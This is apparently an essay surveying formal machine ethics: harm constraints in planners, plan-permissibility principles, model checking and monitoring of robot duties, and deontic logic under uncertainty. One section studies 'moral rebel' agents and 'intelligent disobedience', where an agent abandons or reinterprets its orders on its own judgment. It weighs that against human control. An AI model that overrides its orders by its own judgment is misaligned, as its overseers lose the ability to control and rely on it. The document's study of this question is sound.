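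The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose someone orders a software agent to free disk space, and it considers deleting a paper that nobody has backed up. A dont-disturb constraint protects files without backups. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, there is nothing to protect. Here the file exists, so this doesn't apply.
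2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false. Deleting a file has no such condition.
3. Evade: make the effect harmless, in this case by backing up the paper first.
4. Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each test is quick. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints rather than a numerical score for outcomes because a planner searching for the best score may have to examine every possible plan.

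"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" ranks dont-disturb constraints above orders, and orders above restore constraints. The agent should refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting a user's paper, but it may leave a file uncompressed if it cannot carry out an order otherwise.

Neither dont-disturb nor restore works well for a patient on a ventilator. If dont-disturb protects "the ventilator is connected", a robot can't disconnect the patient even for a moment to clear the tube. With restore, it can, but nothing limits how long she stays disconnected, and an order could justify leaving her disconnected. Protecting "the patient is alive" with dont-disturb doesn't solve this, because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, so their planner can't represent a patient who dies a few steps after a disconnection. Under the same assumption, no harm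 has any other cause, so a duty to prevent such harm would never apply.

They discuss harm through inaction at the end of the paper. A constraint could name the people it covers, so an agent with a constraint on "everyone" would try to stop anyone from violating it. They expect users to find this extremely annoying, and they worry that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. People who wanted the robot to do something else would lose a good deal if it kept watch all the time, even if the robot itself would lose nothing, as it seemed earlier.

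### Judging a whole plan

Clearing the tube also shows why judging each action separately can be a mistake, since disconnecting the patient is bad unless the plan also reconnects her. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, judge entire plans. Their planner also includes events that happen at set times whatever the agent does, such as a trolley rolling forward, so it can represent a death that the agent merely allows. People give each action and each fact a positive, negative or zero value, and a state's value is the sum of the values of its facts.

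Lindner and colleagues define six principles and apply them to the switching and pushing versions of the trolley problem, with five people in danger instead of two:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if … | Switching | Pushing | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deontology** | no action in it has a negative value | yes | no | polynomial time |
| **Utilitarianism** | no reachable final state has a higher value | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
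| **Do no harm** | leaving out parts of the plan wouldn't avoid any harm that remains at the end | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| **Asimov** | no other plan would avoid any harm that remains at the end | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| **No instrumental harm** | no harm that remains at the end is a means to the goal | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
| **Double effect** | it satisfies deontology and no instrumental harm, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and the final state's value is above zero | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

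The last column describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. Checking deontology takes one pass through the plan. (It is easy partly because people have already decided which actions are bad. Lindner and colleagues simply gave pushing a value of −1.)

"Do no harm" is harder to check because the checker may have to test the plan with every possible combination of actions left out. Suppose a plan includes two injections, either of which would kill the patient. If the checker leaves out only one, she still dies, so it has to leave out both to find that the plan killed her. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million combinations. The problem is co-NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a combination that proves the plan impermissible is quick to verify, but no known method always avoids a search that grows exponentially.

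Checking a plan against the Asimov principle is harder still, as far as anyone knows. A checker can tell whether a robot does harm by looking at the robot's own plan, but to tell whether it allows harm, the checker has to consider everything else the robot could have done. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as is planning itself, so checking a plan can be as hard as making one. These are worst cases, and the two-step plan on the ward has only four combinations.

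Under the Asimov principle, an alternative counts even if it doesn't achieve the robot's own goal. A plan to deliver linen is therefore impermissible if the robot could have prevented a death by dropping the linen, which seems right. But the principle, like the Harm Avoidance principle of Limarga and colleagues, can rule out every plan, and it does so in both trolley problems.

The double-effect principle has a similar fault. It requires the final state to have a value above zero, not just a higher value than if the robot did nothing. If a survivor counts as 1 and a death as −1, as with the single person in the trolley example, saving Ann while Ben drowns adds up to 0, so the robot may not save her. In a disaster where most people will die whatever the robot does, the principle would forbid every rescue. Comparing each plan with inaction would fix this.

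Judging whole plans closes a loophole in Weld and Etzioni's constraints. If a patient's ventilator is already off, their constraints allow a robot to reconnect it and then unplug it again, since the patient ends up no worse off than at the start. "Do no harm" forbids this, because the patient would have stayed connected if the robot had skipped the unplugging. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on the same checks to explain how plans differ ethically.

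### Ranking plans by their values

If two rescues are both goals and the robot has time for only one, an ordinary planner returns no plan. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) use the term "moral conflict" for a situation in which no plan satisfies all the robot's values, and they handle it by ranking the plans.

They write values in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over the course of a plan. Gφ means that φ is true from now on, Fφ that it is true at some point, and Xφ that it is true at the next step. The ventilator patient dies if she is disconnected at three successive times, so a designer could express the duty to prevent this as:

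G¬(Off ∧ X Off ∧ XX Off)

The designer sorts the values into levels of priority. To compare two plans, the program starts at the top level. If one plan satisfies every value there that the other satisfies and at least one more, the program prefers that plan. If both satisfy exactly the same values, the program moves down a level. Another version counts how many values each plan satisfies at each level.

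Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its values and aims are, from highest to lowest priority:

1. Never do anything dangerous.
2. Never annoy anyone.
3. Reach the destination, and do so without delay.

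Far from the theatre, the robot asks instead of sounding the horn, because asking does better at level 2, where annoyance is ranked. If the delivery is urgent, a setting called the degree of morality moves the robot's aims up to level 2 and annoyance down to level 3, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre, it asks even if the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues recommend limiting the setting so that the robot's aims can never outrank safety.

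The robot's delivery may itself save a life, but the example treats it only as one of the robot's aims. Suppose a patient near the theatre will bleed to death if the robot waits. A designer might add "the patient stays alive" to level 1, beside "never do anything dangerous". Sounding the horn would then satisfy the first of these values but not the second, while asking politely would do the reverse. In the main version of the ranking, neither plan is better. In the counting version, the plans tie at level 1 and, with the robot's aims at their usual level, annoyance breaks the tie, so the robot asks politely and the patient dies. A designer who notices this problem can avoid it by putting the patient's survival on a level of its own.

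Comparing two plans is quick, and a particular value or set of values always explains why one ranks above the other. Deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so a robot with little time may have to use the best plan it has found.

### Changing the plan on the way

Grandi and colleagues assume a known, unchanging environment. A real robot may discover a casualty after it has set off, so some systems continue to plan while they act. In one that Hayashi and co-authors described in 2025, the planner works with external legal and ethical checkers. According to *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), that work translates legal texts into deontic rules that allow exceptions. Keeping the checkers separate should make it easier to update the rules without rebuilding the planner. But a checker that only approves or rejects plans can't start a rescue that the planner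 never proposed.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues study agents that change their plans for moral reasons. Each agent controls a rescue vehicle on a grid and has orders to fetch a particular victim, but it may come across other victims on the way. Some cells are hazard zones, which stand for dangers such as fire or flooding, and entering one breaks a rule.

All the agents use the same planner, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions. They differ in when they change the resulting list. The amoral agent never does. The deontic agent replaces its next move if another move would keep it out of a hazard zone. The other three can insert a detour to pick up another victim, v′, if the vehicle has room and v′ is nearby. With s as the current state and s′ as the predicted state just after the pick-up, they accept a detour under these conditions:

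- Utilitarian: U(s′) > U(s)
- Utilitarian-deontic: Allowed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)
- Dutiful: Allowed(s, v′) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

*Allowed* means that the victim isn't in a hazard zone, and *CanStillSucceed* means that the agent can still reach its assigned victim in time. The dutiful agent may make only one such detour per mission. U is the utility of a state:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

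Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had a 20 by 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells and a safe haven in one corner. The agent had to pick up each victim within 45 time units and could carry two at once. It considered detours only to victims within five cells.

In one condition, moving into a hazard cell took 6 units of time instead of 1. The deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of scenarios and the dutiful agent in 81.2%. The amoral agent, whose only goal was that rescue, did so in only 72.6%, and the utilitarian agent had the lowest rate. The dutiful agent saved the most victims overall.

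In the other condition, hazards still broke the rule but cost no extra time:

| Agent | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amoral** | no | no | no | 100% |
| **Utilitarian** | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| **Deontic** | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| **Utilitarian-deontic** | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| **Dutiful** | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

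The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.540 victims in this condition, against 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

The deontic agent beat the amoral one only when hazards added travel time. In that case, following the rule also happened to be good navigation, since driving straight across a hazard zone added 20 units to the journey and going round it usually added no more than about 4. An amoral agent that looked for the fastest route would have gone round too, without the rule. When hazards added no time, the direct route always met the deadline of 45, since no two cells on the grid are more than 38 moves apart.

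The deontic and dutiful agents' failures matter more for a duty to protect life. Neither agent entered a hazard zone, so neither could have rescued a victim inside one. The zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, and these two agents failed in just under a fifth of the scenarios, so most of their failures probably involved leaving a victim in the fire. The utilitarian agent's rules also exclude unassigned victims in hazard zones, so no agent makes a detour for them.

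The only norm in the experiment is to avoid hazards, so none of the agents has a duty to save lives in the sense used by deontic logic. The "deontic" agent follows a traffic rule. Saving a life earns points, and the assigned rescue is an order.

The experiment also isn't a fair test of utilitarianism. The formula counts only what happens up to the pick-up, when the agent gains 50 points for carrying someone and loses a few for time. If the detour means that John dies later, the agent loses no points for his death. An agent that maximised the number of survivors would plan to the end of the mission, and with the same information it couldn't save fewer people on average than the dutiful agent. The results are better evidence that a promise can stop a planner that looks only a short way ahead from taking harmful detours.

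### Leaving orders to save a life

Of the agents that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call rebels, the dutiful one rebels only when it can still carry out its orders. That works well when the order is to save someone. But if the order is to deliver linen by noon, the agent may not attempt any rescue that would make the linen late. It doesn't weigh the purpose of an order, and the experiment doesn't include orders that matter less than a life.

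The argument for letting a machine deviate further is that people can't foresee everything when they give an order. Whoever asked for the linen would almost certainly want the robot to drop it and reconnect the ventilator. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite Mirsky, who argues in work on "intelligent disobedience" that a machine should sometimes refuse or reinterpret an order to serve the order's purpose. Asimov's laws likewise require a robot to obey orders only when they don't conflict with the First Law. Weld and Etzioni also put avoiding harm that the agent would cause above obedience, but their agent disobeys by refusing, which is much safer than leaving to do something else.

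One objection to having a robot abandon its task for every alarm is that the alarm will often be false, and the task might be a blood delivery. Another is that other people rely on the robot to follow its orders. If a rescue team believes that the robot is on its way to John, nobody else will go.

Another worry is that a machine that decides for itself when to disobey is hard to control. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft set of rules for the company's own models. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September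 2026).

A robot required to fail a task rather than break a rule could still drop the linen, because doing so only fails a task. The harder case is a rescue that requires breaking a rule, such as one against entering a forbidden area. The three agents that avoid hazards already behave as this requirement demands, and the second condition of the experiment suggests how many victims such behavior could leave unrescued. The amoral agent, which ignored the rule, rescued every assigned victim, while the deontic agent, which obeyed it, lost about 19 in every 100. This comparison overstates the case for breaking rules, since the simulated hazards never damaged the vehicle or hurt anyone in it. In real fires, an agent that ignored the rule might also have lost its passengers.

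Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules beforehand. The blood robot may annoy people when a delivery is urgent, for example by sounding its horn, but urgency never justifies doing something dangerous. Someone still has to decide what counts as urgent. If the robot decides, it may wrongly apply the exception when it misjudges a situation. If a person decides, the robot has to wait for an answer, as under the 2006 method.

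## Checking a machine against its obligations

Suppose designers have settled the duties and exceptions for a robot nurse, and a hospital has to decide whether to let it onto the ward. There are four separate things to check, each with its own method:

| Question | Method | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| **Are the stated duties consistent?** | theorem proving | Could the code require the robot both to give a drug and to withhold it? |
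| **Does the system have the right duties?** | model checking of obligations | Do all the robot's best actions keep the ventilator connected? |
| **Does its program meet them?** | model checking of the program | Can any run of the program end in a preventable death? |
| **Did it meet them in this run?** | run-time monitoring | Did the robot reconnect the ventilator in time last night? |

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a robot can have a duty and fail to carry it out, or a night can pass without a death only because no tube came loose.

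A theorem prover can check whether duties are consistent by searching for a contradiction among them, and a model finder can do so by searching for a situation in which they all hold. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for such reasoning in many deontic logics, including ones that can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. The result depends on which facts the designer includes. The duties to rescue Ann and to rescue Ben are consistent until somebody adds that the rescuer can reach only one of them, so designers have to test the duties together with the emergencies they expect. Consistency also doesn't show that the duties are good, because a code that only requires letting every patient die is consistent.

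### Model checking on a small ward

Model checking is an exhaustive mechanical test of whether a formula holds in a model of a system. Suppose a robot stands beside a patient who dies if her ventilator is off at three successive times. When the ventilator disconnects, the robot first looks at it and then reconnects it, which takes effect one step later. The formula to check is "the patient is always alive". The checker starts with the ventilator connected and follows every possible change:

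1. Connected. Either nothing happens or the ventilator disconnects, which leads to state 2.
2. Off for one step. The robot looks, which leads to state 3.
3. Off for two steps. The robot reconnects the ventilator, which leads back to state 1.

The search ends because no new states remain to explore. The patient is alive in all three states, so the formula holds for a night of any length with any pattern of disconnections.

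The robot might be at the door when the ventilator disconnects. It would then walk to the bed during the first step and look during the second, and the patient would die at the third. The checker returns this sequence as a counterexample, and the designer can fix the program by having the robot skip the look if it had to walk.

The main practical difficulty is the number of states. Ten patients with three states each already have 59,049 combinations.

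### Traffic rules as duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used model checking to find out which duties a driving system has. They took the duties from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division that is supposed to prevent all crashes if every car follows it. The rules forbid a car from hitting anyone from behind, cutting in recklessly or taking the right of way when it hasn't been given. They also allow some assertiveness, since a car that waits for a perfect gap may block traffic.

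Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out two rules as too vague to formalise. One of these, the closest of all the rules to a duty to protect life, requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

Let φ stand for "car α hits the car ahead". The rule about hitting someone from behind could take either of two forms:

- Avoid a collision: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]
- Do not deliberately cause a collision: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]

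Suppose the car is sliding on ice and cannot avoid hitting the car ahead. The duty to avoid a collision then lapses, while the other duty stays in force and is trivially met, as with the matching duties on the ward.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas see advantages in both forms. The first drops a goal that has become impossible, while with the second the car doesn't have to work out whether the duty still applies. But neither requires the sliding car to brake. The first duty no longer applies, and the car would meet the second even if it accelerated. It needs a further rule for unavoidable crashes, such as "hit as slowly as possible".

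The two forms also differ when a crash is only possible. Over a long drive, no action the car takes now can guarantee that it will never hit anyone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the car would then repeatedly violate the duty to avoid a collision, but under their definition it wouldn't have that duty. It could still have the duty not to cause a collision deliberately.

### A crash between two other cars

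The most interesting result about RSS concerns accidents that a car isn't part of. A car that keeps braking may make the car behind it brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. Now let φ stand for a crash between two other cars that α can bring about in some such way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue as follows:

1. RSS makes a car responsible only for avoiding crashes between itself and others, so a crash between two other cars is not its concern.
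2. A car therefore doesn't have to refrain from facilitating that crash. In other words, it may refrain from refraining: [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]].
3. Refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the formula in line 2 is equivalent to [α dstit: φ].
4. The rules therefore allow the car to facilitate the crash.

They conclude that RSS needs refining. That seems right, although their argument doesn't need the step about refraining, because a code that doesn't forbid [α dstit: φ] already permits it.

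Banning [α dstit: φ], the obvious fix, would cover very few cases, because the formula requires α's choice to guarantee φ, and repeated braking usually only makes a crash more likely. The omitted rule about avoiding accidents might work better if it also covers accidents between other people.

### Duties that lapse overnight

Duties also change as events unfold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that two principles one might expect to hold can fail in the logic of the dominance ought. The first is that if a robot ought to see to it that something is true at the next step, it still has that duty when the next step comes. The second is that a robot that puts off a duty keeps it for as long as it can still meet it.

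For example, suppose a robot carrying blood to the operating theatre is beside the ventilator patient at time 4, just after her ventilator disconnects. If it reconnects the ventilator at once, it still reaches the theatre on time and both patients live, which is worth 10. If it delays, it has two options at time 5. It can reconnect the ventilator and arrive too late for the patient in the theatre (worth 5), or leave at once and save only that patient (worth 6). At time 4, the robot ought to see to it that the ventilator is reconnected in time. If it delays, it no longer has this duty at time 5, because leaving is then the only optimal action, even though it could still reconnect the ventilator in time.

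The first principle does hold if the agent acts optimally. With X for "at the next step" and a\* for "the agent takes an optimal action", Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove:

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a\* → X⊙[α cstit: φ]

In the proof, the agent takes an optimal action, and every optimal action guarantees φ at the next step. So φ is true at the next step on every history that remains open, and all the actions available then guarantee it.

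By then, though, the agent can't fail in the duty, so the duty no longer guides it. It would be more useful for the duty to persist after a lapse, but it does so only if the designer has chosen values that make fulfilling it the best remaining option. In the event calculus, by contrast, a duty to reconnect the ventilator stays in force until somebody fulfils it or its deadline passes, even if other things become urgent.

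### Does the car have the duty?

Engineers often describe a controller as an automaton, a set of states connected by actions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give each transition a number and combine the numbers along a run into a value. The value might be the lowest number, such as the shortest time to a collision at any point, or a sum in which later steps count for less. To find out whether the system ought to see to it that A, their algorithm works like this:

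1. For each action available now, build a copy of the automaton that has to start with that action.
2. Find the highest and lowest values of any run of the copy.
3. Discard an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest. The remaining actions count as optimal.
4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether A holds on every run that starts with an optimal action. If so, the system has the duty.

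Step 3 is cruder than Horty's definition when other agents are involved. In the slipped breathing tube example, refitting the tube was better than waiting only because Horty's definition compares the two separately for each of the nurse's choices. If the automaton treats the nurse as part of the robot's surroundings, the algorithm compares the whole ranges, 6 to 10 for refitting and 0 to 8 for waiting. These overlap, so the algorithm still counts waiting as optimal and reports that the robot has no duty to save the patient. The algorithm can miss duties in this way, but it can't report false ones, because an action that is worse when whole ranges are compared is also worse in each separate case.

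Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the algorithm on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Its designer had shown that cars don't collide if all of them use it. In their automaton, other cars can drive recklessly, so a collision is possible from every state except the one where the car has safely given up on joining. In all the other states, the algorithm found no duty to avoid collisions forever, or even at the next step, because the car can't guarantee either by itself.

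Adding the condition that no collision ever happens made no difference. In the definition of a conditional duty, the condition determines which actions are best, but those actions must still guarantee safety on all their histories, including the ones the condition excludes.

They then changed the automaton so that a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another car drives aggressively. When yielding has a high value, a car one step away from the collision state has a duty not to collide at the next step. With other values, refusing to yield becomes optimal, the duty disappears, and the car gains permission to drive aggressively. Another setting removes the car's permission to leave the highway early, which an ambulance might need.

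These results are a good argument for the method, since few people could find a permission to drive aggressively by reading a list of weights. In a follow-up on agents that learn, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) also modify an agent's behaviour so that it meets its obligations.

### Does the program meet it?

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked the choices of a program for unmanned aircraft. The program normally follows plans that obey the rules of the air. When it has none left, a separate planner suggests others, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. The program prefers plans with fewer and less serious violations.

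In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft matches it. There are three plans left, with the severity of each violation in brackets:

- Turn left: breaks the rule about turning right (2).
- Return to base: risks hitting an aircraft (4).
- Make an emergency landing: flies too low (2), and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) or an aircraft (4).

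The program turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base. For each concern φ, Dennis and colleagues proved a formula of this kind, where B means "the agent believes" and L is a list of φ and other concerns at least as serious:

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ, it also believes that every untried plan violates something on the list. The checker covered every order in which the plans might fail, with the other aircraft appearing or disappearing at any point. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per formula.

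The four formulas don't quite establish that the program chooses the most ethical plan. If it made an emergency landing instead of returning to base after the left turn failed, all four would still be true, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further formulas of the same kind can establish the stronger claim.

Their checker runs the actual program, so nobody has to show that a separate model matches the code. But they still modelled the program's surroundings. They wrote a stand-in for the planner by hand for each scenario, and assumed that the aircraft is always in exactly one phase of flight and that the designer knows all the phases. In the abstract of a later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues add the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to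 the best of its beliefs".

### The robot in the far corner

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied the same checker to the robot that kept people out of a hole. They rewrote its decision-making program and replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid that had the hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

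They proved that the robot always reached its destination, and that if it believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person didn't fall in. But they couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one person never fell in and the other fell in with probability 0.71875.

The robot could pass the second test and still lose somebody so often because of its first move. It always went to the far corner, which was the closest it could safely get to its destination. By the time the second person was in danger, the hole was in the way and the robot had no safe path to a rescue. A duty to rescue people whenever possible doesn't stop a robot from moving to a place where it can't rescue them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their program evaluates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a move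 will leave it with only bad options.

They also checked the decision-making part by itself, with four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot collides with something. That makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the program chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too.

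The check is strong evidence that the program's priorities are in the right order, but a different program drove the physical robot. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* explains that the check involved converting the original numerical scores into logical reasoning about outcomes.

### What happened in this run

A run-time monitor tests a formula against the record of a single run, so it doesn't need a model of everything that could have happened. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that other researchers have written the RSS rules in a logic designed for such monitoring. The choice of formula determines whether a warning comes in time. A monitor for "the ventilator is never off at three successive times" detects a violation only as the patient dies, so a useful monitor would check an earlier deadline.

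Priya and Rao (2025) also test records in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, but their records cover many decisions. They add "always", "eventually" and "until" to standard deontic logic and give each moment its own set of acceptable worlds. The logic can therefore distinguish O□p, a duty now that p always hold, from □Op, a duty at every moment that p hold then.

Researchers used the solver Z3 to test data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, against five properties. They report that the data failed three, including a ban on labelling people as likely reoffenders because of their race. They note that they checked only recorded decisions, not the system's inner workings or everything it could do.

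However, their formula doesn't express the ban. They write ¬P(η → σ), where η is true of African-American defendants in the data and σ means that the system labels the person a reoffender. "If η, then σ" is false only when η is true and σ is false, so forbidding it amounts to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which means that every defendant ought to be African-American and unlabelled. Failing this test isn't evidence that COMPAS is unfair, though it may well be. A hospital that formalized "never refuse treatment because of age" in the same way would get an equally meaningless result.

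Two other recent papers also combine duties with time. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) builds models from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and then model-checks them. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming.

Some run-time systems correct actions as well as checking them. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that adjusts a planned action to minimise the squared size of the change plus a penalty for any remaining violation. Suppose a robot plans to give a patient no oxygen when she needs at least 1 unit. If the penalty equals the shortfall, the filter minimises u² + (1 − u), where u is the amount of oxygen. The minimum is at u = 0.5, so she gets half of what she needs. Doubling the penalty would give her the full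 unit. Such a compromise may be acceptable for comfort or privacy, but a duty to keep someone alive needs a hard limit.

### Correct programs with the wrong beliefs or duties

The proofs about the aircraft and the hole concern what the machine believes, so its perception needs separate tests. If a camera fails and the robot never believes that anyone is in danger, a person can fall into the hole and the formula about rescues will still be true.

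The model of the world can also be wrong. On the grid, one of the two people was safe in every possible run, but Winfield's physical robot often saved neither. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to their much cruder environment, where the robot could cross the whole grid in one step.

A machine's duties may be wrong even if its beliefs and model are accurate. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect. If there is a fire at night, it should turn on the lights so that people can see their way out. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Having the lights on is therefore both a small harm and a means to getting everyone out. The doctrine forbids using a harm as a means, so the house doesn't evacuate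 anyone.

The program applied the doctrine as written, so checking only the implementation would not reveal the problem. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios where people agree on the right action, such as "in a fire, always evacuate, day or night". One possible repair is to treat the use of electricity as a separate effect of having the lights on, so that the harm is no longer a means to the evacuation. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes ethical checks throughout a system's development, which might catch such mistakes earlier, but only if someone thinks to include the fire scenario.

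The aircraft paper has a similar problem in another scenario, where an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry on into an aircraft with people aboard. The text ranks hitting the other aircraft as the worst violation and damaging the unmanned aircraft as the least serious, but the printed code reverses these ranks. This is probably a slip, and the published proofs concern a different scenario. Still, a program with those ranks would drive into the occupied aircraft, and a model checker could prove that it had chosen the most ethical plan available.

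## Uncertain outcomes and learned behaviour

A robot with accurate beliefs and sensible duties may still not know what its actions will lead to. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed a well-known example, the miners' puzzle, in 2010. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other shaft, all the water goes into the miners' shaft and all ten die. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner dies.

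| Survivors | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block A** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Block B** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Block neither** | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither seems right, but the dominance ought of stit logic doesn't require it. Suppose we treat the two locations as separate cases, like the nurse's two choices on the ward. Whichever two actions we compare, each is better in one of the cases, so no action dominates another. All three are therefore optimal, and the rescuers have no duty to take any one of them. (Strictly, the miners' location is already settled, so in Horty's logic the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. That is no help to people who don't know which shaft that is.)

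The rescuers can decide by comparing expected values. At even odds, blocking one shaft saves 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so they ought to block neither. Blocking a shaft is better only when they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

### Deriving the duty from averages

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, builds this calculation into a logic called Deontic Action Model Logic. For the miners, it works like this:

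1. List the possible worlds. There are six, since each of the two locations can go with 10, 9 or 0 survivors. The value of a world is its number of survivors.
2. For each action, keep only the worlds that fit it. Blocking A keeps "in A, ten survive" and "in B, none survive". Blocking neither keeps the two worlds with nine survivors.
3. Average the values of the worlds that remain. This gives 5 for each shaft and 9 for neither.
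4. The agent ought to do an action, given a condition φ, if φ is true after the action and no other available action has a higher average.

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. If two actions tie for the highest average, the agent ought to do each of them, so a rescuer who can reach only one of Ann and Ben has two conflicting duties. Cignarale leaves such conflicts unresolved.

The logic treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. The answer can therefore depend on how finely the designer describes the situation. If she distinguishes ten places in shaft A where the miners might be but only one in shaft B, blocking A saves an average of 100/11, or about 9.1, miners. The duty then switches to blocking A, although nobody has learned anything about where the miners are.

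One of the printed axioms also seems to be wrong. Under it, an agent ought to do an action given not-φ exactly when the action is possible and the agent has *no* duty to do it given φ. Blocking A is possible, and the rescuers have no duty to do it given φ, because it isn't the best action. The axiom then implies that they ought to block A given not-φ, which contradicts the result above. Also requiring the action to have the highest average would repair the axiom.

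Cignarale also derives a duty to speak up, much like that of the nurse who knew about an allergy that Uma had missed. Alice has to choose between two drugs. The first nearly always works, except in patients who are allergic to it, and the second works for 40% of patients, allergic or not. Alice doesn't know whether her patient is allergic, so she averages 100 and 0 for the first drug and gets 50. That is more than 40, so she ought to give the first drug. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the first drug's average drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

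### Duties of an agent that learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers usually describe its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ for each step. Writing R for the reward and T for the probabilities, the best achievable value of a state s satisfies:

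V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state s′, assuming the agent always takes the best action.

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) connected this model to stit logic. In its Expected Act Utilitarian logic, an agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], if every action with the highest expected value guarantees A. A can itself be a statement about probability, such as P≥0.99[φ], which means that φ has a probability of at least 0.99.

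This repairs two weaknesses of the dominance ought. Under the dominance ought, a robot with a 99% chance of saving a patient counted as unable to save her. It can now have a duty to see to it that she survives with a probability of at least 0.99. A duty also no longer disappears just because neither action dominates. Suppose again that the robot on the ward would get in the nurse's way, so that refitting the tube is worth 7 if she comes and 6 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 8 if she comes and 0 if she doesn't. If she comes half the time, refitting averages 6.5 and waiting averages 4, so the robot ought to refit the tube. Waiting is better only if she comes more than six times in seven.

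The 2022 ought depends only on what the next action guarantees. Suppose the robot is at the door and needs one step to reach the bed and another to reconnect the ventilator. Walking to the bed doesn't guarantee a reconnection, because the robot could do something else once it gets there. The robot therefore has no duty yet to see to it that the ventilator is reconnected.

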